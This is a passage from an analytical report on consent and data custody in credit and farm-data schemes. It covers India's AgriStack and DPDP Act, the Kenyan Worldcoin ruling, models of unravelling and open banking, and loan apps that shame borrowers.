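Ashwini Kumar Tewari, a managing director of the State Bank of India, doubts that customers know what they are agreeing to. In Free Press Journal's *SBI Managing Director Expresses Concerns Over Mechanism To Obtain Single Consent* (2025) he complains that people give one consent for loans, wealth management and new accounts alike, and that "nobody understands the fine print". He is not a neutral witness, because his bank is the country's largest and has the most to lose when customers can take their records to a rival. His complaint is also hard to reconcile with the Reserve Bank's rules, which require every consent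 file to state a purpose. But a lender can show several files on one screen, and a customer in a hurry for money will approve them all with one press.

Better evidence comes from research on cookie banners, the notices that ask website visitors to accept tracking. Athar, Gosain and colleagues (2025), in *Nobody should control the end user*, surveyed 428 Indians, most of them educated and recruited through social media and universities. Nearly half had trouble finding or using the "Reject" option. About 82 percent said they cared about the privacy of their browsing, yet many did not act on that concern. People with less schooling would presumably find it harder to reject tracking.

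Screen layout also changes the answer. Nouwens and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, varied the design of consent pop-ups in a field experiment with 40 people. Removing the opt-out button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Putting more detailed choices on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The experiment was small and concerned websites, where little is at stake, but if moving a button changes that many answers, those answers were not firm preferences.

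Sahamati's *Consent Guidelines* recommend that a consent screen say why the lender wants the data, how often it will fetch them and how long it may keep them, in everyday words and several Indian languages. A scheme could test whether this sensible advice works by phoning 300 randomly chosen customers the day after they consent and asking who has their statements, for how long and how to stop the sharing. If fewer than half can answer, the operator should redesign the screen and test it again. It could also show customers one of two versions at random and keep the one they understand better, even if fewer of them consent.

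Even when people understand what an operator is asking, their understanding protects them only modestly. When researchers explained the fees on Malawi's Kutchova loans, customers knew more about them and also borrowed more. People who understand a request may still have good reasons to accept something they dislike.

### Whether a farmer can refuse AgriStack

In August 2026 India's agriculture ministry told parliament that it collects farmers' data for AgriStack with their consent, and that only authorised bodies may use the data for specified purposes. According to BioVoice News, the ministry also said it built the system in accordance with the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 and its 2025 rules.

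JP and Saha (2026) reply in *Farmer As Data Point*, published on the legal news site Live Law in October, that AgriStack has a "consent deficit" under that Act. They see the registry as part of a state effort to formalise the farmer. The Act's wording gives their argument about consent considerable support.

Section 6 requires consent to be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and limits it to the data needed for the stated purpose. ICAI's *Consent*, a copy of the section on the website of India's chartered accountants' institute, gives the example of a telemedicine app that asks a user for permission to process her data for medical services and to read her phone's contact list. She agrees to both, but her consent counts only for the medical services because the app does not need her contacts. A lender would have to pass the same test for each item it requests.

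AgriStack fits this definition poorly because some states withhold cash payments from farmers without an ID or refuse to buy their paddy. A farmer's consent is not unconditional if refusing means losing the right to sell a harvest to the state.

The government may not need consent, though, because Section 7 lists uses that require none. According to PwC's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025*, a government body may process personal data to provide a subsidy, benefit, service, certificate, licence or permit if the person consented to such processing earlier, or if the data are already in a government database or register. The central government has to notify which databases count. Land records are an obvious candidate, and if they were notified, a state could use them to pay farmers without asking for their consent.

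Instead of obtaining consent, the state must meet standards in the 2025 Rules. The schedule reproduced in DPDP Wiki's *Second Schedule* requires officials to use only the data they need, make reasonable efforts to keep them accurate, hold them only as long as necessary and tell people whom to contact. These duties would help the brothers in Andhra Pradesh whose names vanished from a land title more than a consent form would, because the state failed to keep the record accurate.

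Exemptions in section 17 weaken the Act. Government bodies need not erase a person's data on request, and the central government can exempt agencies altogether on grounds such as national security. Lenders can investigate a loan defaulter's finances without the usual consent, so a borrower loses much of the Act's protection when a lender is most likely to be chasing her. When Athar and colleagues asked about ten clauses that favour the authorities, respondents were most willing to accept those on national security and least willing to accept one that discourages lawsuits against the government.

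None of this is in force yet. ICAI's *Short title and commencement* puts the start date for the sections on consent, state use and exemptions at 13 May 2027, eighteen months after 13 November 2025. Until then, the ministry is claiming compliance with duties that are not yet binding.

The regulator, the Data Protection Board of India, is not ready either. The ministry in charge invited applications in May but had not finalised any appointment by 14 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). In the same week, the ministry opened registration for consent managers, companies that will help people give, review and withdraw consent across many services. These companies must apply to a board that has no members, as Rijo (2026) points out in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*.

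A ministry that can't accept a refusal should say so. It could rely on section 7, publish what it collects and why, and accept that section's duties. Calling the form "consent" suggests that a farmer who signed it has given up the right to complain. A scheme that says it offers a choice should publish how many people refused and what happened to them. People had no real choice if 99.9 percent agreed and the rest stopped receiving payments.

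### When payment makes consent unfree

Private lenders can apply similar pressure. In CGAP's 2024 survey, a fifth of those who shared bank statements for a loan did so because the lender required it, though this group is small because only about 370 people in the sample had applied for a loan. Lenders can fairly answer that they cannot lend to strangers without knowing something about them. The pressure becomes objectionable when the lender demands more than it needs, or when the applicant cannot borrow elsewhere.

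A Kenyan court dealt with a clearer case in May 2025. Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project run by the company Tools for Humanity, photographed people's irises with a metal orb to give each person a unique digital identity. In Kenya it offered tokens worth about 7,000 shillings, roughly $50. Long queues formed in Nairobi in 2023 until the government suspended the project. The Katiba Institute, a constitutional rights group, brought the case.

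Justice Roselyne Aburili of the High Court held that the companies had broken Kenya's Data Protection Act by collecting iris scans without adequately assessing the risks and by offering cryptocurrency to obtain consent. She ordered them to delete the Kenyan biometric data within seven days, under the data protection commissioner's supervision, and barred them from collecting more without a proper assessment and valid consent.

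The ruling can seem paternalistic. Fifty dollars is a lot of money for many Kenyans, and they go without it if a court forbids the trade. If people knew what they were selling and thought the price was fair, it is hard to see who benefits from the ban.

Two features of the case weaken this objection. The buyer had not properly worked out the risks, so the sellers could hardly have weighed them. And people cannot replace an iris after a leak, as they can a password. Fingerprints were useful to the lender in Malawi because borrowers could not replace them either, so anyone who plans to identify borrowers biometrically should take the ruling seriously. A lender could, for instance, let applicants who decline the scan prove their identity another way and still get the loan.

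### Why refusing can reveal

Even a borrower who understands the request and is free to refuse may gain nothing by refusing. Suppose lenders cannot tell apart four equally large groups of applicants, whose default risks are 4, 8, 12 and 16 percent. The average risk is 10 percent, so everyone pays the break-even fee of 11.1 percent.

Now suppose applicants can share bank statements that prove their risk. The safest group shares at once, since its break-even fee is only 4.2 percent. The average risk among those who don't share rises to 12 percent, so the group with a risk of 8 percent shares too. That raises the average to 14 percent, so the group with a risk of 12 percent shares as well.

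| Groups that have shared | Average risk of the silent | Fee the silent pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 11.1% |
| 4% | 12% | 13.6% |
| 4% and 8% | 14% | 16.3% |
| 4%, 8% and 12% | 16% | 19.0% |

By the end, lenders assume that anyone who refuses to share has a risk of 16 percent, so refusing reveals exactly what those applicants were trying to hide. Economists call this unravelling. Sharing was voluntary, but only the safer half of the applicants has gained. The group with a 12 percent risk now pays 13.6 percent interest instead of 11.1, and nobody in it could have prevented this by refusing.

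Real markets rarely unravel completely, because some people have no records to share or don't know that they can. Suppose half of each group has no bank account. When the account holders in the two safest groups share, everyone else has an average risk of 11.3 percent. Account holders with a 12 percent risk are then better off not sharing, because lenders can't tell them apart from people who have no account. The fee for safe applicants without accounts, the people visibility schemes aim to help, rises from 11.1 to 12.8 percent because others began to share.

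A lender that sees no bank statements cannot tell someone who has never heard of account aggregators from someone who is hiding debts. As long as most loans are made without an aggregator, not sharing records through one is weak evidence of hidden debts, and refusing does an applicant little harm. As more loans go through aggregators, refusing will do more harm, and the people slowest to hear of the system will be penalized too.

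### How sharing can weaken competition

In the example with four groups, the safest borrowers gained. *Open Banking* (He, Huang and Zhou, 2023) shows that when borrowers choose whether to share their bank data with a rival lender, all of them can end up worse off, even the safe ones.

Open banking policies let customers share their bank records with other firms, as the account aggregator system does. The usual argument for them is that a bank knows its customers better than its rivals do, so the rivals hold back from competing and the bank can overcharge. In He, Huang and Zhou's model, a bank and a fintech lender each test an applicant privately and then offer a rate, and the borrower takes the lower one.

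A simplified version shows how the result arises. Eighty percent of applicants are safe and always repay, and 20 percent are risky and repay nothing. Each lender's test passes every safe applicant and catches some of the risky ones. No applicant will pay more than 36 percent interest, and lenders pay nothing for the money they lend.

A lender with the weaker test has to worry about why an applicant accepts its offer. Often the reason is that the other lender caught a problem and refused. The weaker lender protects itself by charging more and by sometimes making no offer, so the stronger lender has less need to undercut it. The stronger lender's average profit per dollar requested is

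π = r × (s − w)

where r is the share of risky applicants, s is the share of them that the stronger test catches and w is the share that the weaker test catches. The weaker lender makes nothing. Profit depends on the gap between the tests, however good they both are.

| Bank catches | Fintech catches | Average rate for safe borrowers | Risky applicants who get a loan | Profit per $100 requested |
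|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 29% | 75% | $8 |
| 50% | 50% | 17% | 70% | None |
| 50% | 90% | 20% | 40% | $8 |

If the fintech starts out as good as the bank and customers' data raise its catch rate to 90 percent, only the fintech gains. Safe borrowers pay 20 percent instead of 17, and risky borrowers are refused more often, though a regulator may not object to the refusals.

Safe borrowers would prefer that nobody shared their data. But a borrower who refuses on her own looks like she has a reason to avoid the better test, so she shares, as does everyone else, and the right to refuse does not protect them.

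The result reverses when the newcomer starts far behind. If the fintech could catch only 10 percent before sharing, safe borrowers paid 29 percent, and they gain whether the data bring it level with the bank or well past it. He, Huang and Zhou therefore conclude that sharing helps borrowers when it evens out what lenders know and can hurt them when it gives a lender that already had good information a decisive lead. The example also leaves out the benefit of a better test preventing loans that would have failed.

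A regulator can look for this condition. The Reserve Bank requires a lender that draws records from the aggregator system to supply its own records too, if it holds any of the listed kinds. The list includes deposits, shares, insurance policies and tax returns, but does not mention phone or shopping data. A fintech lender can therefore combine a bank's statements with app data that the bank cannot get, which might give it an overpowering lead. Nobody has shown that this has happened in India. Banks still made 47.3 percent of aggregator-based lending by value in the half year to March 2026, so they have not withdrawn. The test would be whether safe customers' rates fell after lenders joined, and by how much.

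### When other people's data reveal you

The models so far assume that a person who shares nothing remains unknown. In *Too Much Data* (2022), Acemoglu, Makhdoumi, Malekian and Ozdaglar drop this assumption. People resemble their neighbours, relatives and colleagues, so data about some people help to predict others. Economists call this kind of effect on people outside a deal an externality.

Suppose Alice and Bob each value their privacy at $10, and a company would gain $8 from knowing each of them fully. No deal should take place, because each sale would destroy $2 of value. But their data have a correlation of 0.8, so once Alice sells, the company can predict 0.8², or 64 percent, of the variation in Bob's data. Bob has then lost $6.40 worth of privacy without being asked, and selling his own data would cost him only the remaining $3.60.

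Alice is in the same position if she expects Bob to sell. So the company can buy from both for $3.60 each, $7.20 in total, and gain $16. Alice and Bob together lose privacy worth $20 to them, so the outcome is worse than no trade even though both agreed freely. The price is low because each is selling something that the other has mostly given away. It doesn't show that they care little about privacy, though companies like to claim it does.

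Credit scores for people who have never borrowed, like the poverty scores in Togo, depend on this kind of inference. If most people in a district have shared their bank statements, a lender can make a fairly good guess about someone who refuses. The correlations in credit data are usually much weaker than 0.8, so the guess is more accurate for a group than for one of its members, but lenders set their prices by group.

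Satellites record farmland without farmers' consent. Farmers in Punjab did not agree to the sensors that count their fires, and they could only change the hour at which they lit them. A picture of a field is not obviously personal until somebody links it to a name, so for farm monitoring, the time to ask for consent, or to impose limits by law, is when a registry links a plot to its farmer.

### The case for asking anyway

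Defenders of consent can argue that it is still useful, even though these arguments can make it look worthless and critics sometimes treat it that way. Without it, a lender doesn't have to state what it wants the data for. The specimen consent files contain a purpose, an expiry date and a limit on fetches only because someone has to approve them.

People also seem to care about the choice more than their clicks suggest. CGAP's *Data Privacy Concerns Influence Financial Behaviors in India, Kenya* describes a study where low-income customers chose between hypothetical loans and generally preferred the more expensive one if it protected their privacy better. People spend hypothetical money more freely than real money, so CGAP followed up with experiments. CGAP's *Trust and Awareness Will Be Key for Open Finance Adoption in India* reports an earlier Indian survey in which 73 percent of those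 unwilling to use an aggregator said they were uncomfortable with a third party handling their data.

Dignity is harder to measure, but it matters even when a person's answer changes nothing. An official who asks before photographing someone's home treats her as a person with a say, and people notice the difference. Dignity is a reason to ask for consent even if asking doesn't lower anyone's interest rate.

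The most practical argument for asking for consent is that a court can enforce it as a promise, though it is less useful as evidence that the person wanted the deal. Because a consent file names the purpose, a borrower whose lender used her statements for something else can prove a breach without showing that it harmed her. Under section 6 of India's Act, the company must prove that it gave proper notice and obtained consent. In Kenya, the defective consent was one of the judge's grounds for ordering the iris scans deleted.

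The Internet Democracy Project, an Indian research group, reached a similarly mixed conclusion in its 2021 study of account aggregators. It found that they improved on earlier ways of obtaining consent but still had many weaknesses, and it warned against treating them as a complete solution while the rest of the system stayed the same.

### Limits that do not depend on each person's answer

Unravelling and externalities are problems that no individual can solve by answering differently, so the remedies have to apply to everybody at once.

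The bluntest option is to ban certain kinds of data. The Reserve Bank of India forbids lending apps to read a phone's contact list, call logs or photos, even if the borrower consents. This protects people who would have refused, because lenders can no longer draw conclusions from a refusal. But it also stops app lenders there from building the kind of call-log score that worked in South America, so some people with no other history may miss out on a loan.

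If the law forbade all sharing, all four groups of borrowers would pay 11.1 percent again. The riskiest group would pay almost 8 percentage points less than with sharing. The safest would pay nearly 7 points more, and some of them would stop borrowing. A ban makes most sense for data that add little accuracy or do much harm if they leak. Contact lists would probably do enough harm to justify a ban even where they predict well.

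A less drastic option is a purpose limit, a rule that data collected for one stated use may not serve another. It lets a lender see the statements for a loan decision but not sell them to an insurer. Sahamati's members have drawn up a library of templates that cap what a consent may request for each use. For example, an app that helps people track their spending should fetch data no more than 45 times under a consent that lasts at most a year. Sahamati reports that monthly data transfers fell by 22.5 percent while consents continued to grow, and credits these standards. If the standards were the cause, common caps reduced data transfers when millions of separate approvals had not.

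Lenders helped write the caps for lending, which is an obvious weakness. The purposes listed in Sahamati's library also include monitoring a borrower's accounts to collect overdue loans and measuring the impact of government schemes on their beneficiaries. Both are lawful, but borrowers and beneficiaries might have set tighter limits if they had sat on the committees. A regulator could consult both groups and then adopt the templates as binding rules.

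Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog (2021), in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, argue that companies should owe a duty of loyalty to the people whose data they use, and should not be allowed to use it against those people's interests even with their consent. Doctors and lawyers work under comparable duties. A lender with a duty of loyalty could not use bank statements to find out when a borrower is desperate enough to accept a higher fee, or favour customers who repay late because they are profitable.

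Lina Khan and David Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, object that company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, who profit from the practices the duty would forbid. Lenders and borrowers also have opposing interests in the price of every loan, so a general duty would leave judges much to decide. A short list of forbidden uses would be easier to enforce. India's Act calls any organisation that decides how to use personal data a "data fiduciary", a term usually reserved for someone who must act in another's interest, but imposes no general duty of loyalty.

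Collective consent deals with externalities most directly. If Alice and Bob could bargain together, they would demand at least $20 for their data, but the company would pay at most $16, so the harmful sale would not happen. Acemoglu and colleagues propose a technical alternative, in which an intermediary removes the part of each person's data that reveals information about others before the company sees the data. This requires knowing the correlations in advance and trusting the intermediary.

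For farm data, the group could be a village assembly or a cooperative. It could let a bank use the village's crop records in return for a lower interest rate and a deletion date, with some negotiating seats reserved for tenants. A single smallholder can't get such terms. But assemblies have their own powerful members, and a landowner who refuses to sign a tenant's card could still vote on how the tenant's data is used. The vote should be secret, and each person should keep the right to stay out. That right protects people better if the group has already forbidden the bank to count a refusal against them.

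## Decide who holds the records and who may pass them on

Whether a borrower agrees alone or through a village assembly, she then depends on whoever keeps her records. A scheme has to assign several separate powers over those records rather than settle the usual question of who owns the data, because nobody can own a record the way a farmer owns a goat.

### Six powers, and why property law fits them badly

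Suppose Amina, who grows maize, sends Joseph 500 shillings by mobile money for fertiliser. Somebody has to decide who may see, correct, copy, sell or delete the phone company's record of the payment, and who may block others from using it. Amina and Joseph both need to see the record. Joseph must not be able to delete it, because it is Amina's proof that she paid. Amina may want a lender to have a copy, while Joseph may not want anyone to know how much he sells. The phone company has to keep the record to balance its books, but that doesn't give the company the right to sell it.

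The owner of a goat has nearly all of these powers, which works because only one household can milk the goat. Any number of lenders can use the record of Amina's transfer at once while she keeps her own copy, so economists would call the record nonrival. Property remedies fail for the same reason, since a court can order a thief to return a goat but nobody can check that a company has given back every copy of a file. Where no rule exists, whoever collects the record has nearly all six powers in practice.

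### The state: India's farmer registry

India's government says that each state owns the data in its part of AgriStack. In *Digital Identities to Farmers* (2026), a written answer to parliament, the Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare also says that farmers have "full control" over sharing their data. Both can be true only if ownership and control are different powers. The state can change or delete an entry, while the farmer can decide whether a bank sees it.

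According to Vikaspedia's *Agri Stack*, which reproduces text from the project's portal, the states compile the farmer registry and the central government keeps a cached copy. The same text limits the link between a farmer and a plot to "non-legal" purposes such as planning and delivering schemes, so an entry should not count as proof of title.

Public custody has advantages. A state can try to register every farmer, including those no company would profit from, and it has no competitors to hide the data from. Some of AgriStack's early critics wanted more state control. The *Response to IDEA Consultation Paper* (2022), a reply to the ministry's original plan, argues that the plan left ownership of the system unclear and that the system must belong to the central and state governments.

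The weakness of public custody is that a farmer can't go elsewhere. The state writes the entry, uses it to refuse her paddy and hears her complaint. Other branches of government, including the police, may also want the data.

### The firm: a good record that stays with one lender

Lenders and telecoms normally treat customer histories as their own. The South American telecom in the first study of phone-based scoring could rank its customers better than the credit bureau could.

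Suppose one stranger in ten defaults, so a lender has to charge strangers 11.1 percent to break even. A customer who has repaid ten phone loans has a 4 percent risk of default, so the break-even fee for her is 4.2 percent. If other lenders can't see her record, they treat her as a stranger. Her own lender can then charge her just under 11.1 percent and make about $6.70 on every $100 it lends her, a situation economists call lock-in.

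Lenders can reply that they paid for this knowledge. A lender that charges strangers 8 percent loses $2.80 on every $100, and it may accept the loss because it expects to earn the money back from those who turn out to be reliable. If rivals could take these customers after their first loan, the lender would charge strangers more or turn them away. This is a good argument for some lock-in, but it applies better to a lender than to a telecom, which collects call logs for billing and takes no risk to get them.

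Firms also resist sharing records when governments ask. In *Learning Like a State*, Fourcade and Gordon describe how Baihang, a credit consortium controlled by China's central bank, tried to make financial technology companies share their loan data. Alibaba and Tencent, the two largest, resisted.

Farmers also face lock-in through their machines. According to *Farmers Are Getting Control Of Their Equipment Back* (Liu and Trendacosta, 2026), the tractor maker John Deere for years made repairs nearly impossible for anyone but itself and its authorised shops. The company must soon open repairs to farmers.

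### The individual: portable accounts and tractor data

When a customer can take her financial history to another lender, that lender has a record to judge her by. Britain's competition regulator ordered the nine largest banks to let customers send their account data to other firms, and the system started in 2018. India's account aggregators also let customers share their data this way. European data protection law gives people a general right to move their personal data between companies, although regulators read it as covering data the person provided or the company observed, not the scores the company calculated.

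The European Union's Data Act extends this idea to machines. People who own, rent or lease a connected product, such as a car or a farm machine, can get the data they help create by using it and have it sent to someone else, such as an independent mechanic or an agronomist, according to the European Commission's *Data Act explained*. Most of the Act has applied since September 2025, and since 12 September 2026 manufacturers have had to design new products so that users can access the data, according to *Data Act*, a guide from the German chambers of commerce (DIHK).

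The Act divides powers over the data instead of naming an owner. The manufacturer can keep the data, but the law firm Garrigues explains that the manufacturer may disclose non-personal data to third parties only if its contract with the user provides for this. In the firm's example, a cooperative's tractors record engine use, soil humidity and fuel consumption in the manufacturer's cloud, and a member who farms one of the plots asks for the data from his tractor.

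But the rights go to whoever owns, rents or leases the machine. If a farmer hires a contractor who brings his own combine harvester, then on the Commission's wording the contractor, not the farmer, can claim the yield map of her field. Farm machinery makers evidently expect disputes about this, because their association's guide, CEMA (2025), has a section on contractors, farmers and data ownership, and another on protecting trade secrets.

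The Data Act also excludes information that a manufacturer infers through substantial further work, and it bars recipients from using the data to build a competing machine. FIGIEFA's *One year of the Data Act* (2026), an announcement by independent car-parts distributors, notes that EU lawmakers are already considering changes. Rights over tractor data don't help a smallholder in Malawi who farms with a hoe and has a basic phone.

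Individual rights also run into the limits of individual consent, because a lender can treat applicants who decline to share as bad risks.

### The collective: cooperatives, codes and Indigenous data

Groups can bargain where individuals cannot. JoinData, a Dutch cooperative set up by agricultural organisations, lets farmers manage in one place which companies may receive data from their dairy herds, for example. The farmer still decides, but the cooperative runs the system that routes the data and has no farm products of its own to sell.

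A looser form of collective control is a code that companies promise to follow. The American Farm Bureau Federation agreed on principles with large suppliers in 2014, and Australia's National Farmers' Federation published a farm data code in 2020. Under the American principles, farmers own the information their farms generate, but they are also expected to reach agreement with anyone else who has an economic interest, such as a landowner or tenant. This is an acknowledgement that there is seldom a single owner. Codes are inexpensive and can spread good contract terms quickly, but they bind only the companies that sign, and a company that breaks one mostly risks embarrassment.

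Farmers don't always trust their own organisations with data either. AHDB, a British body funded by a levy on farmers, has proposed a Farm Data Exchange. In August it had to reassure farmers that the exchange would stay voluntary and under their control (Kay, 2026, *AHDB defends Farm Data Exchange against GFC comparisons*). Their worry is reasonable, because a supermarket can make a voluntary scheme compulsory by buying only from farmers who join.

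Indigenous peoples make a stronger claim, that a people should have authority over data about them, even data that no single member could claim. Since 1998, First Nations in Canada have worked from four principles (ownership, control, access and possession), and they run their own regional health survey on that basis. Possession means physically holding the data, which makes the other three principles much easier to enforce. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019, which stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They were written in response to a movement in science that asks researchers to make data easy to find and reuse, whoever the data describe.

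Applied to AgriStack, the principles would let Adivasi communities help decide how the registry records a forest title held by four brothers, instead of only asking for a correction afterwards. Collective control has problems too. Leaders can ignore women or tenants, and somebody has to pay for servers and lawyers. Development Gateway's *Farmer-Centric Data Governance*, a set of reports and case studies, argues for giving farmers control because digital farming may otherwise move power and profit away from them. It does not measure what farmers gain from that control.

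### The case for consumer ownership

The best-known economic argument for giving individuals control of their data, made by Jones and Tonetti (2019) in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, is based on the fact that many firms can use the same data at once, rather than on privacy. If sharing costs almost nothing and helps every firm make better products, the worst outcome is that each firm keeps its data to itself.

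Their example is self-driving cars. Each company learns from the miles its own customers drive and could also learn from its rivals' miles. The data a firm can learn from are

D = [αx + (1 − α)x̃N] × Y

where Y is the data its own customers generate, x is the share of those data it uses, x̃ is the share of other firms' data it can get, N is the number of firms and α is the weight on its own data. When there are many firms, even a small x̃ adds far more data than the firm could collect itself. Output rises with D to the power 0.06, so doubling the data raises output by about 4 percent.

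A firm that owns data has a reason to hoard it, because a rival that buys it may drive the firm out of business. This is a poor reason from society's point of view, since another firm would take over the product. Consumers who own the data don't have this fear, so they weigh the price against their privacy and sell to several firms. The table gives the results of the main numerical example.

| Who controls the data | Share of its own customers' data a firm uses | Share passed to other firms | Welfare, % of the best possible |
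|---|---|---|---|
| An ideal planner | 56% | 56% | 100% |
| Consumers | 49% | 49% | 99.5% |
| Firms | 100% | 13% | 92.5% |
| Firms, with all sales banned | 100% | 0% | 40% |

Firms therefore use more of their own customers' data than people would like and pass on less than would be useful. Jones and Tonetti tried many other values for the harm from lost privacy and the threat from rivals. Firm ownership sometimes did better, but never by more than 0.7 percent.

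They present the numbers as an illustration, not an estimate. The 40 percent figure comes from a model in which every firm can learn from every other firm's data, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of a narrow ban such as India's rule against reading borrowers' contact lists.

### What the model leaves out

The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous* objects that one firm's data are often useless to another. It cites interviews in which technologists considered how to use exported Facebook data to compete with Facebook. The interviewers compared this to rebuilding an office block from its furniture. If firms cannot learn from each other's data, the gain from wider sharing disappears.

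This objection is fair for engine readings in a manufacturer's private format but weak for lending. A record that someone repaid ten loans on time is useful to any lender, and Jones and Tonetti themselves mention credit bureaus as a long-established way to share such data widely. In Guatemala, some borrowers who learned about the bureau got loans from other lenders.

A more serious problem for lending is that Jones and Tonetti's model, as they acknowledge, leaves out firms that use data to set a different price for each customer or refuse some of them. The model fits photographs of diseased maize well, since each one improves a program that every farmer can use. It fits bank statements less well, because lenders use them mainly to sort people, and some people end up paying more as a result.

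The model also assumes that selling my data reduces only my privacy, but Acemoglu and colleagues show that my neighbour's sale can reveal something about me too. Making each of us the legal owner of our own data does not prevent this.

An owner whose data hardly matter also has little bargaining power. *The Economics of Social Data* (2020) considers a case in which everyone's record is a noisy measurement of the same thing, such as how well a new seed does in a district. If the noise in each record has four times the variance of the thing being measured, a company with records from N farmers can explain a share N / (N + 4) of the variation. That share is 96.15 percent with 100 farmers and 96.12 percent with 99. The economic case for a cooperative is that all 100 farmers could ask a good price together, even though the last one to join has almost nothing to sell alone.

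But when a company wants to know about a particular borrower, other people's repayments cannot fully replace her own, so she has something to sell. Individual control therefore makes more sense for personal repayment histories, and collective control for pooled data about seeds, soils and pests.

### Firms that profit from records the state makes

Jones and Tonetti study data that customers produce by dealing with firms, but much of the data in visibility schemes exists because a state required people to produce it, through taxes, courts, licences and censuses. Fourcade and Gordon compare this to minting money. Private firms build on these records much as banks build private credit on state money. Many American data brokers started by digitising the files of courthouses, licensing boards and county tax assessors, and sometimes sold the results back to the government.

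They also point out that rich people usually pay more tax, but poor people may have to hand over more data, because officials want proof before they pay a benefit.

India's lending infrastructure fits this account. The RBI Innovation Hub's *Unified Lending Interface (ULI)* describes a single connection that gives lenders access to digitised state land records, satellite data and records of farmers' milk deliveries. Panda reported in Business Standard that by December 2025 the interface had 64 lenders and land records from eight states, but the Reserve Bank had not disclosed how much the lenders had lent through it. In July 2026 the central land department discussed linking its own systems to the interface, according to IANS's *Govt explores integrating land records with Unified Lending Interface*.

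A lender that uses a land record takes nothing away from the state, so this is not theft, and a farmer who gets a loan without five trips to the bank gains too. But Fourcade and Gordon are right to ask who has a claim on what a firm makes from public records. A state could give lenders access to its records on condition that they publish their lending to smallholders or cut their fees by part of what they save on paperwork. Without figures on the loans, nobody can tell how lenders and farmers are sharing the gain.

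### Who can use AgriStack

In July 2021 the Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare (2021) told parliament that it shared no private farmer data with private organisations. It also listed agreements with companies to test ideas, including a Microsoft pilot in 100 villages. Under a more ambitious agreement, Amazon would build a "National Agri Data Stack" and help start-ups develop services for farmers, according to Down To Earth.

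By December 2022 the minister was saying that access to the farmers' database was "with the Government only" and that no private company was helping develop it, according to FII News' *Tomar assures* (2022). In August 2025 the government still shared AgriStack data only with its own agencies, for welfare schemes, according to AgriTimes' *Digital Agriculture Mission powers farmer IDs, crop data for smart services* (2025). The ministry's February 2026 answer refers instead to "authorized entities" with which farmers may share their data.

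AgriStack's design has allowed for company access since at least 2024. Chawla (2024), an official presentation, shows the private sector connected to its data interface, and the portal text names banks, agricultural technology firms and "value-chain companies" as possible users. According to ISSCA's *Crop Loan to Farmers (Kisan Credit Card)*, the government portal that fills in loan applications from the registries already sends each application to several banks at once, with the farmer's consent.

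These statements don't necessarily conflict, because a bank can receive one farmer's record with her permission without being able to browse the database. But "authorized entities" could mean ten banks or a thousand companies. The government could clarify this by publishing the entities' names, what each may fetch and how often it fetches it.

On 30 November 2026 Ramachandran proposed a "Chinese wall" between running AgriStack, building its technology, selling services that use it and resolving disputes. A company that uses farmers' data commercially should not set the access rules or judge complaints about its own conduct. Amazon's early agreement would have put the rule on access at risk, because the firm building the system was also to help businesses profit from it. Ramachandran also wants farmers' organisations, including those of tenants, women and Adivasi communities, to have a say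 in decisions.

Separating complaint handling from the companies that use the data would not stop them from using it, so critics who object to any commercial use will find this too weak. But it would make abuses easier to discover, because the people handling complaints would not depend on the firms they investigate. Complaints against the state should also be handled independently, since a ministry that wants high enrolment figures is a poor judge of complaints about enrolment.

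### Terms to settle before collecting any records

1. Name one legal body as custodian of the master copy, and list every other copy, including caches and backups. The custodian should not lend money or sell farm supplies. For each of the six powers, write down who has it and who can overrule them.

2. Log every look-up, with the user, the time, the purpose and the consent or law that allows it. People should be able to read the log of their own record by phone or at a village office. An auditor can draw 100 look-ups at random each month and ask to see the loan application or benefit claim behind each one.

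3. List recipients by name and forbid them to pass the records on without fresh permission. The same terms must bind their contractors. The European Commission's *Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access and use* offers wording to start from. The custodian can also plant a few invented people, with working phone numbers, in each recipient's copy. If a debt collector calls one of the numbers, the custodian knows who leaked it.

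4. Cover inferences as well as raw data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists seven states that information passes through, including inferred, generated and remembered, and argues that traditional rules govern only the first, when somebody collects it. If a lender deletes a borrower's bank statements but keeps her score, she has gained little. Scores should expire, and she should be able to see and dispute them as she can the records. The contract should also say what happens to models trained on the data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models as well as photos, so such a term is not unrealistic.

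5. Give borrowers a copy of their own repayment history in a form that other lenders accept. It weakens lock-in, and it means that a reliable borrower doesn't become a stranger again when her lender closes.

6. Plan for the holder's sale or bankruptcy. Customer data may then be the most valuable thing left. When part of the casino company Caesars went bankrupt, assessors valued its loyalty programme at nearly $1 billion, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, more than two dozen US states went to court over the sale of its customers' DNA data. A contract can require any buyer to keep the old limits and give people time to delete their records first. But some countries' courts ignore clauses that end a contract merely because one side is insolvent. It is safer for a lender to query records that a public body or a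 trust holds, and to keep no more than it needs for its open loans, so that creditors find little to sell.

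## Prevent records being used against the people in them

Even a scheme with a careful custody agreement can harm the people in its records. A lender may use its data to shame borrowers who fall behind, a government may give its deportation officers a list of benefit recipients, and an army may capture the database. A regulator can punish the lender, but a government can change its own rules, and an invading army can ignore them.

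### Loan apps that shame borrowers

Some lending apps ask for permission to read a phone's contacts, photos and messages, then copy them to the lender's servers. If the borrower pays late, collectors write to relatives and friends. *The Cost of Convenience* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) reproduces a threat to send a picture of a borrower's mother to everyone. Another message told a borrower's contacts that "he is a criminal and he is declared wanted". The paper also cites reports of suicides among users in India, Pakistan and the Philippines.

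Lenders message a borrower's contacts about unpaid debts because a borrower without collateral still has a reputation to lose. Suing over a $15 loan costs more than the loan itself, while a message costs almost nothing. Group lending also relied on pressure from neighbours, but those neighbours had agreed to be responsible for the debt, and the borrower's contacts have not.

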